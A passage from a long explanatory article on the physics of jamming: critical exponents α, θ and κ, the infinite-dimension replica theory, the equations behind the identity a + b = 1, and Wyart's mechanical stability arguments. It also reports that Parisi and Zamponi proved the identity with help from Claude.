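# Why the 2026 Parisi–Zamponi proof about jamming was simpler than expected

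## Jamming, its critical exponents and the question of a + b = 1

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles becomes rigid as its density rises. Grain poured into a silo jams, as do the droplets in mayonnaise and the sand on a beach. In 2014 five physicists published a theory of this transition that contains three numbers, a, b and c. When they solved the equations on a computer, a and b added up to 1 to every digit they calculated, but none of them could derive the result. Two of the five, Parisi and Zamponi, have since proved it in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (2026). They obtained the proof in conversation with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and it was much simpler than what they had spent years looking for.

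### Rigid but disordered

In 1727 the clergyman Stephen Hales squeezed dried peas in an iron pot to see how they pressed against each other. Arceri, Corwin and O'Hern count this as the first academic study of jamming in *The Jamming Transition and the Marginally Stable Solid* (2022). Isaac Newton and James Clerk Maxwell tried to calculate the properties of such packings, but found only bounds on the number of contacts each particle needs.

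In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Francesco Zamponi starts his explanation of jamming with a box of frictionless tennis balls floating in zero gravity. When there are only a few balls, they have plenty of room and bounce off each other and the walls like gas molecules. Adding balls or inflating those already there shrinks the free space until, at a critical density, neighbours hold every ball in place and the whole collection locks. Without gravity or friction, only crowding can make the collection rigid.

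Balls can also lock into a crystal, like oranges stacked at a market, but that takes time. Compressing them quickly freezes them in a jumble instead. According to Zamponi's 2015 lecture slides, *Exact computation of the critical exponents of the jamming transition*, such a jumble of spheres in three dimensions fills about 64 per cent of the available space, though the exact figure depends on how the balls came together. The densest crystal fills 74 per cent.

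The difference that matters for the theory is the number of contacts. In the densest crystal each ball touches twelve others. In a jammed packing it touches six on average, and six is the bare minimum. The reason is a count that goes back to Maxwell. N balls in d dimensions have Nd coordinates, and it takes at least one contact per coordinate to pin them all. Every contact serves two balls, so the average ball needs 2d contacts, which makes six in three dimensions. Physicists call a packing with exactly this number isostatic. (The count leaves out a few loose balls that rattle about in holes in the packing and carry no force.)

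A packing can look almost crystalline and still count as jammed, provided its contacts are irregular. In *Universal Jamming Criticality and Self-Organizing Principles*, Zhang, Si and colleagues (2026) simulated perfect crystals and then made the particles slightly unequal in size. However small the differences in size, below some threshold pressure the packing's stiffness and number of surplus contacts changed with pressure in the way typical of jamming. Only the perfect crystal did not behave this way. In three dimensions, the threshold pressure scaled as the square of the spread in sizes.

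### What the exponents measure

Close to a transition, quantities often follow a power law, in which one is proportional to another raised to a fixed power, called a critical exponent. For example, when slightly soft balls are compressed past the jamming point, the average number of contacts per ball rises above 2d in proportion to the square root of the extra density. The exponent is 1/2, so quadrupling the extra density doubles the extra contacts.

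Physicists care about exponents because they vary less than most other properties of a packing. Unlike the density at which balls jam, they don't depend on the history of the compression, as far as theory and simulation can tell. Three of them matter here.

The exponent α describes near-contacts, the many pairs of balls in a jammed packing that almost touch. If D is the diameter of a ball and r the distance between two centres, the gap between the surfaces is r − D. As the gap shrinks, the density of pairs with that gap grows as (r − D)^(−α). With α at about 0.41, the density is nearly seven times higher when the gap is a hundred times smaller.

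Balls that touch press on each other, and θ describes how rare the weak forces are. The probability density of a force f falls as f^θ when f becomes small, with θ at about 0.42, so forces a hundred times weaker are about seven times rarer. A push from outside opens some of the contacts that carry weak forces and closes some of the small gaps. The stability of a packing therefore depends largely on how many of these contacts and gaps it has, which θ and α describe.

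The exponent κ is defined for a different setting, where the balls are hard and still moving. As they approach jamming, their pressure p (more exactly, pressure divided by density and temperature) goes to infinity and their room to move goes to zero. The mean square displacement, which measures how far a ball strays as it vibrates, shrinks as p^(−κ), where κ is about 1.42. Raising the pressure a hundredfold therefore reduces the mean square displacement by a factor of nearly 700. If each ball merely rattled in a cage formed by its nearest neighbours, κ would be 2, as in a crystal, and the factor would be 10,000. Vibrations near jamming are thus much larger than independent rattling would allow. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2014) presents this as support for the view that the balls move cooperatively.

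### Why physicists solve the problem in infinite dimension

Theorists usually start with a case they can solve and then add small corrections. For a thin gas, that case is a gas without collisions, and for a crystal, it is the perfect lattice. Neither works for a dense, disordered packing. Its particles interact too strongly to be treated as a nearly collisionless gas, and unlike in a crystal, nobody knows their positions in advance.

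Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2016), in *Glass and Jamming Transitions*, describe a way round this that physicists in several other fields also use. The method is to treat the number of dimensions, d, as adjustable, solve the problem for infinite d, and then correct the solution for finite d by treating 1/d as a small quantity. A position in d dimensions is a list of d numbers, and a sphere is the set of all positions within a fixed distance of a centre.

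The problem gets easier as the dimension d grows because the number of spheres that could fit around a given one increases exponentially, while a jammed sphere has only 2d contacts. The few neighbours it touches have so much room that their positions are practically independent of each other, and effects that involve three spheres at once become negligible compared with those that involve two. Physicists can then replace the whole system with a single representative particle in average surroundings, an approach they call mean-field theory. In infinite dimension this replacement is exact in the sense theoretical physicists give the word, but Zamponi adds in a footnote to his slides that the solution is "not rigorous for the moment".

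In simulations of jamming from two dimensions up to twelve, the exponent for small gaps stays close to 0.4, which suggests that an answer in infinite dimension is relevant to ordinary three-dimensional spheres. The same would not be true of ordered packings, because the best crystal in 8 or 24 dimensions owes its density to peculiarities of that dimension.

### Basins within basins

The positions of all the balls together can be represented as one point in a very large space, where only arrangements without overlaps are allowed. In a liquid, the point can move everywhere in this space. In a glass, which is a liquid that has become too dense to flow, it stays in one region, or basin. The 2014 paper on fractal landscapes compares this to boating. When the water is high, a boat can reach any place. As the level drops, the water separates into lakes with mountains between them, and each lake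 is a different glass. As it drops further, every lake becomes a wetland, with ponds that divide into smaller ponds. The very bottom of each pond is one jammed packing with its own network of forces.

Full replica symmetry breaking, or fullRSB, is the mathematical description of a landscape of basins within basins. Giorgio Parisi invented it around 1980 for spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. A replica is a copy of the system, and the method compares how far apart the copies are. If every pair of copies is equally far apart, the replicas are symmetric. If some pairs share a basin and others do not, there are two distances, and the symmetry is broken in one step. In the full version, there are infinitely many levels and the distances form a continuous range. Among any three states, at least two of the three distances are equal, just as two sisters in a family tree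 are equally distant from their cousin.

The extra levels change the predicted exponents. The one-step theory gives α = 1, θ = 0 and κ = 1 at jamming, and Zamponi calls the first two values "plain wrong" in his slides. Only the full hierarchy gives the values quoted above. A simulation that Charbonneau and colleagues ran for their 2014 paper also shows signs of the hierarchy. They took one glassy arrangement of spheres, compressed it to an enormous pressure in several independent runs, and compared which spheres ended up in contact. The runs agreed more closely as the pressure of the starting arrangement rose, as one would expect if successive divisions of the basin settle the contacts bit by bit. If a glass were a single smooth basin, the contacts should have been settled as soon as the liquid froze, and every run should have ended with the same ones. This evidence is qualitative, but it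 comes from spheres in finite dimension.

A fullRSB state is always marginally stable, meaning it is exactly at the edge of instability. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push in any direction, but if the bowl is flat in one direction, a push that way meets no resistance. In the fullRSB solution, the quantity corresponding to the bowl's curvature is exactly zero in one direction at every level of the hierarchy. One can call this phase-space marginality.

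A jammed packing is also mechanically marginal, meaning that it has just enough contacts to be rigid. Losing a single contact can therefore set off a motion that requires no energy and extends through a large part of the packing. Mechanical marginality is a property of the network of contacts, while phase-space marginality is a property of the solution of a set of equations, and it is not obvious that the two are related.

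### The relation that nobody could derive

*Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III* (2013), a long paper by Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Zamponi (CKPUZ), derives the fullRSB solution for hard spheres. The paper appeared in the Journal of Statistical Mechanics in 2014. Close to jamming, the CKPUZ equations reduce to a simpler set, whose solution depends on the exponents a, b and c. These exponents describe functions inside the theory and can't be measured directly, but they determine the three physical exponents.

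| Exponent | What it describes | Power law | In terms of a, b, c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Pairs of balls at small gaps | (r − D)^(−α) | a/b | 0.41269 |
| θ | Weak contact forces | f^θ | (c − a)/(b − c) | 0.42311 |
| κ | Mean square displacement at high pressure | p^(−κ) | 1 + c | 1.41574 |

The values of a, b and c are 0.29213, 0.70787 and 0.41574. CKPUZ could derive the relation b = (1 + c)/2, but could only infer a + b = 1 from the numerical values.

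The physicist Matthieu Wyart and his coworkers had meanwhile derived two relations between α, θ and κ from the mechanical stability of packings, without relying on infinite dimension. The CKPUZ exponents satisfy those relations only if a + b = 1, so until this identity was proved, the link between the two kinds of marginality rested on a numerical agreement.

Parisi and Zamponi posted their proof on 2 June 2026, and the Journal of Statistical Mechanics published it on 1 July. Both men work at Sapienza University of Rome, and Parisi received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disordered systems. They used two versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, in a conversation of 40 prompts. They spent most of it solving the equations numerically and asked for a proof only at the end. Opus 4.7 produced the proof with very little supervision. Parisi and Zamponi pointed out inconsistencies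 in an early version, and after the model corrected them, the two men checked and edited the text.

Parisi and Zamponi proved one relation between two exponents in a theory of spheres in infinite dimension. The theory and the values of its exponents date from 2014, and the proof did not change those values. Nor does it fix the exponents by itself, since c still has to be calculated numerically. Some of the coverage overstated the result. Live Science's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* said the 40 prompts led to "a publishable solution to the jamming problem", but there is no single jamming problem.

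The 2014 equations contain two unknown functions, J(t) and a rescaled probability density p₁(t). Parisi and Zamponi believed that a + b = 1 must follow from some deep and direct relationship between the two functions that they were failing to see. The proof was simpler than expected because it needs no such relationship. If one multiplies the equation for p₁ by a well-chosen function built from J and integrates by parts, most of the terms cancel. The condition of marginal stability eliminates two more, leaving 1 − a − b, multiplied by a positive number, equal to zero.

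## The 2014 equations and the numerical evidence for the identity

The proof of a + b = 1 starts from two equations, one for J(t) and one for p₁(t), which Charbonneau and colleagues (CKPUZ) derived near the end of a long calculation. The exponent b follows from c by a short scaling argument. But a and c come from separate conditions, and neither condition gives an obvious reason to expect a simple formula connecting them.

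### Turning the hierarchy into a variable

CKPUZ considered m copies, or replicas, of the whole packing and assumed that basins divide into smaller basins through k levels. The mean square distance between two copies of a sphere can take k values, from Δ₁ for copies that share only the largest basin down to Δₖ for copies in the same smallest one. CKPUZ derived the equations for any k and then let k go to infinity, which turned the list of distances into a continuous function Δ(y). The variable y is the position in the hierarchy, and it rises from 1 for the largest basins to 1/m for the smallest.

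In the finished equations, m is a parameter that physicists can set to any value, whole or not. The pressure is proportional to 1/m, so jamming, where the pressure is infinite, corresponds to m = 0. In that limit y runs from 1 to infinity.

At large y, Δ(y) falls as y^(−κ), with the same κ that describes vibrations under pressure. At a high but finite pressure p, the hierarchy stops at a value of y proportional to p. The spheres vibrate inside the smallest basins, so their mean square displacement falls as p^(−κ). CKPUZ found that with any finite number of levels the displacement falls as 1/p, as in the one-step theory, so adding levels one at a time would never have produced the right exponent.

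The equations are simpler in terms of a close relative of Δ(y), the profile γ(y):

γ(y) = yΔ(y) + ∫ Δ(z) dz, with z running from y to 1/m.

Both terms on the right contain one more power of y than Δ(y) does, so at large y the profile falls as γ∞·y^(−c), where γ∞ is a constant and c = κ − 1.

### The two flow equations

The theory's other variable, h, is the gap between the surfaces of two spheres, divided by their diameter and multiplied by the dimension d so that it stays finite as d goes to infinity. The gap is measured with each sphere at the average position about which it vibrates. Spheres placed at these average positions can overlap slightly, even though the actual spheres cannot, so h can be negative. Pairs with positive h are separated, while pairs with negative h are pressed together, and at jamming the force between them is proportional to the size of h.

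Now take a pair with a given h and let both spheres vibrate. What is the probability that they don't overlap? If h is large and positive, it is practically 1. If h is negative, only an unusual vibration keeps them apart, and the probability falls off like the tail of a bell curve. The logarithm of this probability, suitably rescaled, is therefore close to zero for positive h and close to the parabola −h²/(2γ) for negative h. CKPUZ subtracted the parabola and called the remainder ĵ(y, h). It changes from level to level of the hierarchy according to the equation

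∂ĵ/∂y = (γ̇/2y) · [ĵ″ − H/γ − 2y(hH/γ)ĵ′ + y(ĵ′)²].

A dot means a derivative with respect to y, and a prime a derivative with respect to h. H is the step function, equal to 1 for negative h and 0 for positive h. (Both papers write it as θ, although it has nothing to do with the force exponent.)

The second function, P̂(y, h), is a rescaled probability density: it describes how common each value of h is at level y. It obeys

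∂P̂/∂y = −(γ̇/2y) · e^(−h) · {(e^h P̂)″ − 2y[e^h P̂(ĵ′ − hH/γ)]′}.

Near h = 0, the factors e^h and e^(−h) are close to 1, and the equation reduces to one for a cloud of random walkers in a current. The term with two derivatives makes the cloud spread, and the term with one derivative carries it along. The prefactor −γ̇/2y, which sets the rate of spreading, is positive because γ falls as y rises.

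The equation for ĵ is nonlinear, because it contains the square of ĵ′, and does not involve P̂. The equation for P̂ is linear, with ĵ as a given function. One solves for ĵ outwards from the innermost level, where it is zero at jamming, and for P̂ inwards from the outermost level, y = 1, where its form is known. A third equation gives γ(y) from an average over P̂. Since γ(y) appears in both flow equations, all three have to be solved together.

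These equations closely resemble the ones that describe Parisi's hierarchy in spin glasses. Parisi and Zamponi point to the step function as the difference. It comes from the rule that hard spheres cannot overlap, and it has no counterpart in a magnet.

### Three regions and the exponent b

Near jamming, only large values of y matter for the exponents. CKPUZ used physical intuition and numerical solutions to conjecture that, at large y, P̂ has a different form in each of three ranges of h.

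| Range of h | Form of P̂ | Pairs it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, of size y^(−c) | y^c · p₀(hy^c) | Touching pairs; p₀ gives the distribution of forces |
| Either sign, of size y^(−b) | y^a · p₁(hy^b) | Pairs in the matching region, between touching and separated |
| Positive, much larger than y^(−b) | p₂(h) | Separated pairs; p₂ gives the distribution of gaps |

The exponents satisfy a < c < b. P̂ grows into a peak of height y^c on the touching side but stays finite on the separated side, so it has to drop steeply in the matching region between them, which narrows as y grows.

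The physical exponents follow from requiring neighbouring forms to agree where they meet. On the touching side, if p₀ vanishes as the power θ of its argument when h approaches zero, then p₁ must grow as the same power towards negative h in the matching region. The p₀ form gives y^c·|hy^c|^θ and the p₁ form gives y^a·|hy^b|^θ. These have the same power of y only if c + cθ = a + bθ, so θ = (c − a)/(b − c). On the separated side, P̂ does not depend on y. If p₁ falls off as the power −α, then y^a·(hy^b)^(−α) must not depend on y either, so α = a/b.

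CKPUZ could not obtain p₀ from such arguments, because it depends on P̂ across the whole hierarchy, including how P̂ starts at y = 1. The function p₁ is the same whatever the starting point, up to a constant factor. This is why the exponents can be universal even though the density at which spheres jam is not.

The relation b = (1 + c)/2 comes from balancing the rate at which the cloud of walkers drifts against the rate at which it spreads. For touching pairs, the drift pulls h towards zero and changes P̂ at a relative rate proportional to 1/y. The spreading rate is the diffusion coefficient divided by the square of the region's width. The coefficient −γ̇/2y falls as y^(−c−2) and the width as y^(−b), so the spreading rate goes as y^(2b−c−2). If b were smaller than (1 + c)/2, spreading would become negligible at large y, and if b were larger, spreading would dominate the drift. The two rates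 balance only if 2b − c − 2 = −1, which gives b = (1 + c)/2.

Since κ = 1 + c, b is half of κ, so the width of the matching region shrinks in proportion to the square root of Δ(y). The region is about as wide as the distance over which spheres vibrate at that level of the hierarchy. Within that distance, one can't say whether a pair of spheres is touching or separated.

### The equations for J and p₁

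With b known, CKPUZ replaced h by the scaled variable t = hy^b/√γ∞ and looked for solutions of the form

ĵ = −(c/2y) · J(t) and P̂ = y^a · p₁(t).

When this assumed form, called an ansatz, is inserted into the flow equations and only the leading terms at large y are kept, every term in a given equation has the same power of y. The powers cancel, leaving two ordinary differential equations in t. Below, primes mean derivatives with respect to t, and H stands for H(t).

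The equation for J is

(c/2)J″ = (cH − b)tJ′ + J − H + (c²/4)(J′)².

The term with J″ comes from spreading. The terms −btJ′ and J appear because the height of ĵ shrinks as 1/y and its width as y^(−b), while J keeps its shape. The two terms with H act only for negative t and come from the parabola that CKPUZ subtracted. The last term is the nonlinear one. The boundary values J = 1 at t = −∞ and J = 0 at t = +∞ match the behaviour of ĵ deep on the touching side and far on the separated side, respectively.

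For p₁ the equation is

(c/2)p₁″ = (a − cH)p₁ + (b − cH)tp₁′ − (c²/2)(J′p₁)′.

The terms ap₁ and btp₁′ appear because the height of P̂ grows as y^a while its width shrinks. The terms with cH represent the drift of touching pairs towards h = 0. The last term is a further drift that depends on J, and it is the only link between the two equations. One can solve for J first, for any c between 0 and 1, and then treat it as a known function in the equation for p₁.

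The behaviour of p₁ at its two ends restricts the exponent a. To join up with p₀ and p₂, p₁ must grow as |t|^θ towards −∞ and fall as t^(−α) towards +∞. Most solutions don't, because at each end the equation allows both a power law and a solution that grows faster than any power. A solution that follows the correct power law on the left generally contains some of the faster-growing part on the right, and for a given c only special values of a remove it. These values are called eigenvalues. The frequencies of a guitar string arise in the same way, because only certain waves fit between two fixed ends. Most of the eigenvalues belong to functions that are negative somewhere. Since p₁ represents a probability, it has to be positive, which leaves one value of a for each c and so defines a curve, a(c).

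Before turning to the full equations, CKPUZ studied a toy model with J set to zero. They found a = 0.29110 for c = 0.4 and a = 0.38923 for c = 0.5. They remarked that no simple ratio of polynomials in c gives a, because the condition behind it is "quite involved". Adding b = (1 + c)/2 to these values gives 0.99110 and 1.13923. The sum a + b rises with c and equals 1 at only one point, somewhat above c = 0.4. Restoring J makes the values of a only slightly smaller.

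### How marginal stability fixes c

The conditions so far allow any c between 0 and 1, so another condition must fix the point on the curve a(c). In the CKPUZ calculation, that condition is marginal stability.

The fullRSB solution is a stationary point of an entropy, so small changes in the distances between copies leave the entropy the same to first order. The solution's stability depends on the second-order change. The response has several independent modes, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the solution resists that kind of change. Stability here depends on the replicon mode, which changes the distances between copies within the same innermost basin. CKPUZ showed that its eigenvalue is exactly zero.

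To write this down it helps to define F(y, h) = H(h) − γĵ″, a function that equals 1 for pairs deep on the touching side and 0 for pairs far on the separated side. The replicon eigenvalue is zero if

(φ̂/2) · ∫ e^h P̂ F² dh = 1,

where φ̂ is the density of the packing, rescaled to stay finite in infinite dimension. CKPUZ derived this equation by differentiating the one that determines γ(y), and it holds at every level of a fullRSB solution. With a finite number of levels it fails, because the derivation needs γ(y) to vary continuously.

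At very large y, only touching pairs contribute to the integral, and F is 1 for all of them. The integral then counts contacts, and the equation gives 2d per sphere at any density, which physicists already knew from simulations. The theory therefore reproduces Maxwell's minimum from marginal stability, without assuming it.

For the exponents one needs a further step. Since the integral equals a constant at every y, its derivative with respect to y is zero. Working out the derivative with the help of the two flow equations gives

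∫ e^h P̂ · [2F²(1 − F) − (γ/y)(F′)²] dh = 0.

Outside the matching region F is either 0 or 1. In both cases F²(1 − F) vanishes, and so does F′, because F is constant there. Only the matching region contributes. Within it F becomes a function of t alone,

f(t) = H(t) + (c/2)J″(t),

which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, since a jump in J″ at t = 0 cancels the jump in H. The remaining powers of y cancel because 2b = 1 + c. What is left is a relation between two numbers:

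D = 2N, where N = ∫ p₁f²(1 − f) dt and D = ∫ p₁(f′)² dt.

Here f, N and D no longer stand for a force, the number of balls and their diameter. The integrals N and D both measure how f falls from 1 to 0, weighted by p₁. A steeper fall would make D larger, because D contains the square of the slope, and N smaller, because f would lie between 1 and 0 over a shorter interval. The condition D = 2N therefore determines how steep the fall has to be.

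For each c, one can now calculate J, then a and p₁, and finally the ratio N/D. The correct c is the one that makes this ratio one half. Zamponi summarized the scheme to an audience in Kyoto by saying that the boundary conditions give the relations between a, b and c, and marginal stability fixes the one remaining free exponent.

### The numbers

CKPUZ solved the equation for J by shooting. One guesses a starting slope, integrates across to the other side, sees by how much the result misses the required boundary value, and corrects the guess. They found a by bisection, which means trapping the right value between one that is too low and one that is too high and halving the interval again and again. They then adjusted c until D = 2N. The result was

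a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787, c = 0.41574.

The precision depends on how finely one divides the range of t and how far out one cuts it off. CKPUZ estimated the error to be less than one unit in the last digit and called this conservative.

It takes a minute to get from these numbers to the physical exponents:

- α = a/b = 0.29213/0.70787 = 0.41269
- θ = (c − a)/(b − c) = 0.12361/0.29213 = 0.42313
- κ = 1 + c = 1.41574

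The published value of θ is 0.42311. The difference is due to rounding. Near the solution, θ changes almost six times as fast as c, so an error of half a unit in the fifth decimal of c can shift the fifth decimal of θ by almost three units.

The identity is visible in this arithmetic. The sum of a and b is 1.00000, and the denominator in the formula for θ, b − c, is 0.29213, the same as a. These two observations are equivalent, because b = (1 + c)/2 implies that b − c = 1 − b. The identity can therefore be written as a + b = 1 or as b − a − c = 0, and it appears in the proof in the second form.

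CKPUZ also checked whether the full flow equations lead to the scaling forms they had assumed. They solved those equations by iteration at m = 0 and φ̂ = 10, using 100 levels spaced logarithmically up to y = 10,000. The function Δ(y) was continuous and followed a power law at large y that agreed with κ = 1.41574. As y increased, the rescaled curves for ĵ and P̂ moved closer to J and p₁. This is good evidence for the ansatz and for the rough size of the exponents. But comparing plotted curves cannot determine the fifth decimal of a + b, so the case for the identity depends on the more accurate solution of the two ordinary equations.

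When CKPUZ first present the numbers, they say only that they find a = 1 − b "within our error". In the conclusions, they say that they could not prove this relation, a + b = 1, unlike b = (1 + c)/2, "which we proved", but that it holds "within arbitrary numerical precision". The five printed decimals are not enough to show this by themselves. The phrase presumably means that the agreement continued however accurately they solved the equations.

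Other descriptions were less careful about the difference between a proof and a calculation. In their shorter paper on fractal landscapes, Charbonneau and colleagues say that α and θ satisfy one of Wyart's mechanical relations "to within numerical precision". In their 2016 review, they wrote that the exponents "precisely obeyed" the mechanical relations, although nobody had published a proof from the equations for J and p₁ in the meantime.

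### Strong evidence without a reason

The agreement to five decimals was unlikely to be a coincidence. If a could have fallen anywhere between 0 and c, the chance of its being within 0.00001 of 1 − b would have been about one in 20,000. There was also only one formula to try, since agreement with Wyart's relations requires exactly a + b = 1, so the match did not come from testing many formulas until one fit. Each further matching digit makes a coincidence ten times less likely, and Parisi and Zamponi later had Claude repeat the calculation to check the identity at high precision. By 2026 there was little doubt that it was true.

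A calculation of this kind still can't rule out a discrepancy beyond the last digit. A more serious limitation is that the long searches used to find a and c don't show why the two values should be related. Nor could CKPUZ vary c to study how the identity arises, because it holds at only one point on the curve a(c).

For a given c, the requirement that p₁ have the right power laws at both ends determines a, without using marginal stability. Marginal stability then determines c through a balance between two integrals over the matching region, and 1 − b does not appear in that balance. It is therefore odd that the selected point is exactly where the curve a(c) crosses the line a = (1 − c)/2. Parisi and Zamponi write that the identity is compatible with both conditions but "not manifest in either".

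In the 2026 paper, Parisi and Zamponi mention for the first time another numerical check of the identity, which they never published. At some point they had also tried a solution for p₁ that changes sign once. This function has no physical meaning, because a probability cannot be negative, but it satisfies the same equation with a different eigenvalue. For any given c, its a differs from the physical one, so the two solutions can both satisfy a = (1 − c)/2 only at different values of c. The check therefore tested the identity at a second, independent point, and it held there too. This suggests that the reason for the identity lies in the form of the equations and not in anything peculiar to the physical solution, such as p₁ being positive.

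## The mechanical argument for the same relations, and the packings that test it

Besides the numerical agreement, there was mechanical evidence for a + b = 1. In 2012, a year before CKPUZ presented their solution, Matthieu Wyart considered what happens when one contact in a jammed packing opens. If the packing is stable, it must not become denser, and this requirement ties α to θ. Two years later, Wyart and his coworkers found another relation, which ties κ to θ. In the CKPUZ theory, each relation holds only if a + b = 1.

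### Just enough contacts

Maxwell found the number of contacts in an isostatic packing, 2d per ball, by counting motions. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014) count forces instead in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*. The forces on each ball have to balance in all d directions, which gives Nd equations for N balls. Every push on one ball comes with an opposite push on another, so d of these equations follow from the rest. That leaves (N − 1)d equations, and each contact adds one unknown force.

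With one more contact than equations, exactly one pattern of forces is possible, and the pressure sets its overall strength. A packing of 16,384 spheres in three dimensions therefore needs 49,150 contacts. With 49,149, the only forces that balance are zero, and the packing gives way under pressure. With 49,151, the positions of the spheres no longer determine the forces.

Removing a contact from an isostatic packing frees exactly one motion that keeps all the other contacts closed. Physicists call this motion a floppy mode. *Marginal Stability in Structural, Spin and Electron Glasses* (2014) explains that a packing that already had a floppy mode would not be jammed, because it could flow along that mode. Rigidity depends on the number of contacts in the whole packing, not on any local arrangement, so opening a single contact usually moves balls everywhere.

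### Opening the weakest contact

Wyart (2012), in *Stability at Random Close Packing*, considered N frictionless balls of diameter D in a box whose walls press inwards with pressure p. Take two touching balls that press on each other with a force f, and push them apart by a small distance s while every other contact stays closed. The balls follow the floppy mode, and the volume V of the packing changes by an amount ΔV, where

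p·ΔV = s·f − A·N·⟨f⟩·s²/D.

Here ⟨f⟩ is the average contact force and A is a constant of order one.

The term s·f is the work needed to separate the two balls against the force between them, and this separation makes the packing expand. The other term arises because touching pairs slide sideways round each other as the rest of the balls rearrange. By Pythagoras' theorem, a pair that shifts sideways and stays in contact must move slightly closer along its original direction, which lets the walls move in. Each pair contributes an amount proportional to s², and the number of pairs is proportional to N.

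When s is small, the packing expands, because s² is much smaller than s. But once s exceeds a distance s* of about D·f/(N⟨f⟩), the contraction is larger than the expansion, and the packing is denser than it was originally. Pressure favours the denser state, so the original packing was not stable.

The near-contacts determine whether the balls can move that far. Somewhere in the packing, two balls that almost touched will meet, and their new contact blocks the motion. The packing is stable if this happens before s reaches s*.

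The danger is greatest at the weakest contact, where s* is smallest. Since the probability density of forces falls as f^θ, the fraction of forces below a given f is proportional to f^(1+θ). The number of contacts is proportional to N, so the weakest of them has a force for which this fraction is about 1/N. This gives a force of about ⟨f⟩·N^(−1/(1+θ)), and therefore

s* ≈ D·N^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)).

The same reasoning gives the smallest gap. The fraction of gaps below a given size is proportional to that size to the power 1 − α, so the smallest gap is about D·N^(−1/(1−α)). Neighbouring balls move relative to each other by roughly s, wherever they are in the packing, so a new contact forms when s is about as large as the smallest gap. For this to happen in time in a large packing, the smallest gap must shrink with N at least as fast as s* does. That requires 1/(1 − α) ≥ (2 + θ)/(1 + θ), which rearranges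 to

α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

With the CKPUZ exponents and 10,000 balls, the weakest force is about 0.0015 of the average, and both s* and the smallest gap are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ of a diameter, leaving out constants of order one. If α were 0.3 and θ stayed the same, there would be fewer tiny gaps. The smallest gap would be about 12 times s* with 10,000 balls and 44 times s* with a million, so the new contact would come too late.

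A near-contact carries no force, so it is not counted among the contacts that make a packing isostatic. Kallus and Torquato (2014), in *Marginal stability in jammed packings*, say that near-contacts are irrelevant to static stability but, like weak forces, matter for dynamic stability.

### Why packings should be at the edge

The inequality assumes that the balls are perfectly hard and smooth and that the packing is isostatic. It also assumes that opening the weakest contact moves balls throughout the packing, just as opening a typical one does. Finally, it assumes that forces and gaps follow power laws down to the smallest values, and are independent enough for the estimates of the smallest ones to hold. Wyart argued for the extended motions from the way forces spread through an isostatic packing, but hypothesized that opening the weakest contacts also produces them. If opening those contacts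 moved the rest of the packing less than opening typical ones does, the inequality would take a different form.

Even then, the result is only an inequality, which a packing with far more near-contacts than necessary would easily satisfy. The argument for equality concerns how packings form.

Suppose that a packing violates the inequality and its weakest contact opens. The balls move well past s* before a new contact stops them, and by then the force at this new contact is much larger than the weakest forces elsewhere. It changes the forces throughout the packing by a similar amount, up or down. Some of the weak ones would have to become negative, meaning that the balls would have to pull on each other. Hard balls can't do that, so more contacts open, more new ones form, and the result is an avalanche that rearranges a large part of the packing. Such avalanches can end only when the inequality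 holds. At that point there is little left to drive the packing further, so it should come to rest very near the edge of stability, where

α = 1/(2 + θ).

Wyart noted that certain spin glasses, and electrons frozen in place in a disordered insulator, satisfy similar stability bounds with equality or nearly so. But this is an analogy, and the avalanche argument shows only that packings can't stop before they reach the edge, which doesn't rule out some going well beyond it. When Wyart wrote, the measurements were too scattered to show whether packings satisfy the bound with equality. One accurate value of θ, 0.2, came from sheared packings for which nobody had measured α. Equality would have required an α of about 0.45, and the values for other packings were between 0.4 and 0.5.

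### Contacts that only buckle

One of the assumptions turned out to be wrong for many contacts. Lerner, Düring and Wyart (2013), in *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings*, calculated what happens when each contact in a simulated packing opens. They found that a contact can be weak for two reasons. Opening some weak contacts causes a motion that extends through the whole packing but hardly changes its volume, as Wyart had supposed. Opening others causes a large motion in only a few balls next to the contact and a very small one everywhere else.

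A typical example of such local buckling is a ball held between strong contacts that lie almost in one plane. The strong forces nearly cancel, and a weak contact on one side balances what remains. When the weak contact opens, the ball can pop through the plane without disturbing its surroundings much.

Buckling contacts have their own force exponent, θℓ (ℓ for "localized"), and their own stability condition. Only a few balls contribute to the contraction, so s* is larger by a factor of N than it would be for an extended motion with the same force. But the distant balls move much less than s, so the contact must open further to close a gap among them. Combining both effects, Lerner, Düring and Wyart obtained α ≥ (1 − θℓ)/2. The earlier inequality still holds, but θ now describes only the contacts whose motions are extended.

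Lerner and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 packings of 2,000 spheres, 4,500 packings of 1,000 spheres and 9,000 packings of 125 spheres. Half of the spheres in each packing were 1.4 times as large as the others, which prevents crystals from forming. They measured α ≈ 0.38, θ ≈ 0.44 and θℓ ≈ 0.17. With these values of θ and θℓ, each inequality requires α to be at least about 0.41. The measured α is slightly too low, but they say the difference is within their numerical error.

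Their most direct evidence for equality comes from counting unstable contacts, which requires no fitted exponents. They checked every contact to see whether opening it could make the packing denser, and found roughly two such unstable contacts per packing. The fraction of unstable contacts fell as 1/N, so their number stayed about the same as the packings grew, as one expects at the edge of stability. Large packings well inside the stable region would have no unstable contacts, and if packings violated the inequalities, the number would increase with N.

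### From weak contacts to the size of vibrations

The relation for κ applies to balls that are still moving, just below the jamming density. DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014), in *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, replaced the collisions between neighbouring balls with springs. Two balls separated by a small average gap collide often, and the average force between them is proportional to 1/gap. The stiffness of the spring is proportional to 1/gap², and so to the square of the force, which means that a contact with a tenth of the force has a hundredth of the stiffness.

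Let ε be the distance to the jamming density. Typical gaps are proportional to ε, and the pressure to 1/ε. If each ball were held only by springs of typical stiffness, its mean square displacement would be inversely proportional to that stiffness, and so proportional to ε². This would give κ = 2, as in a crystal.

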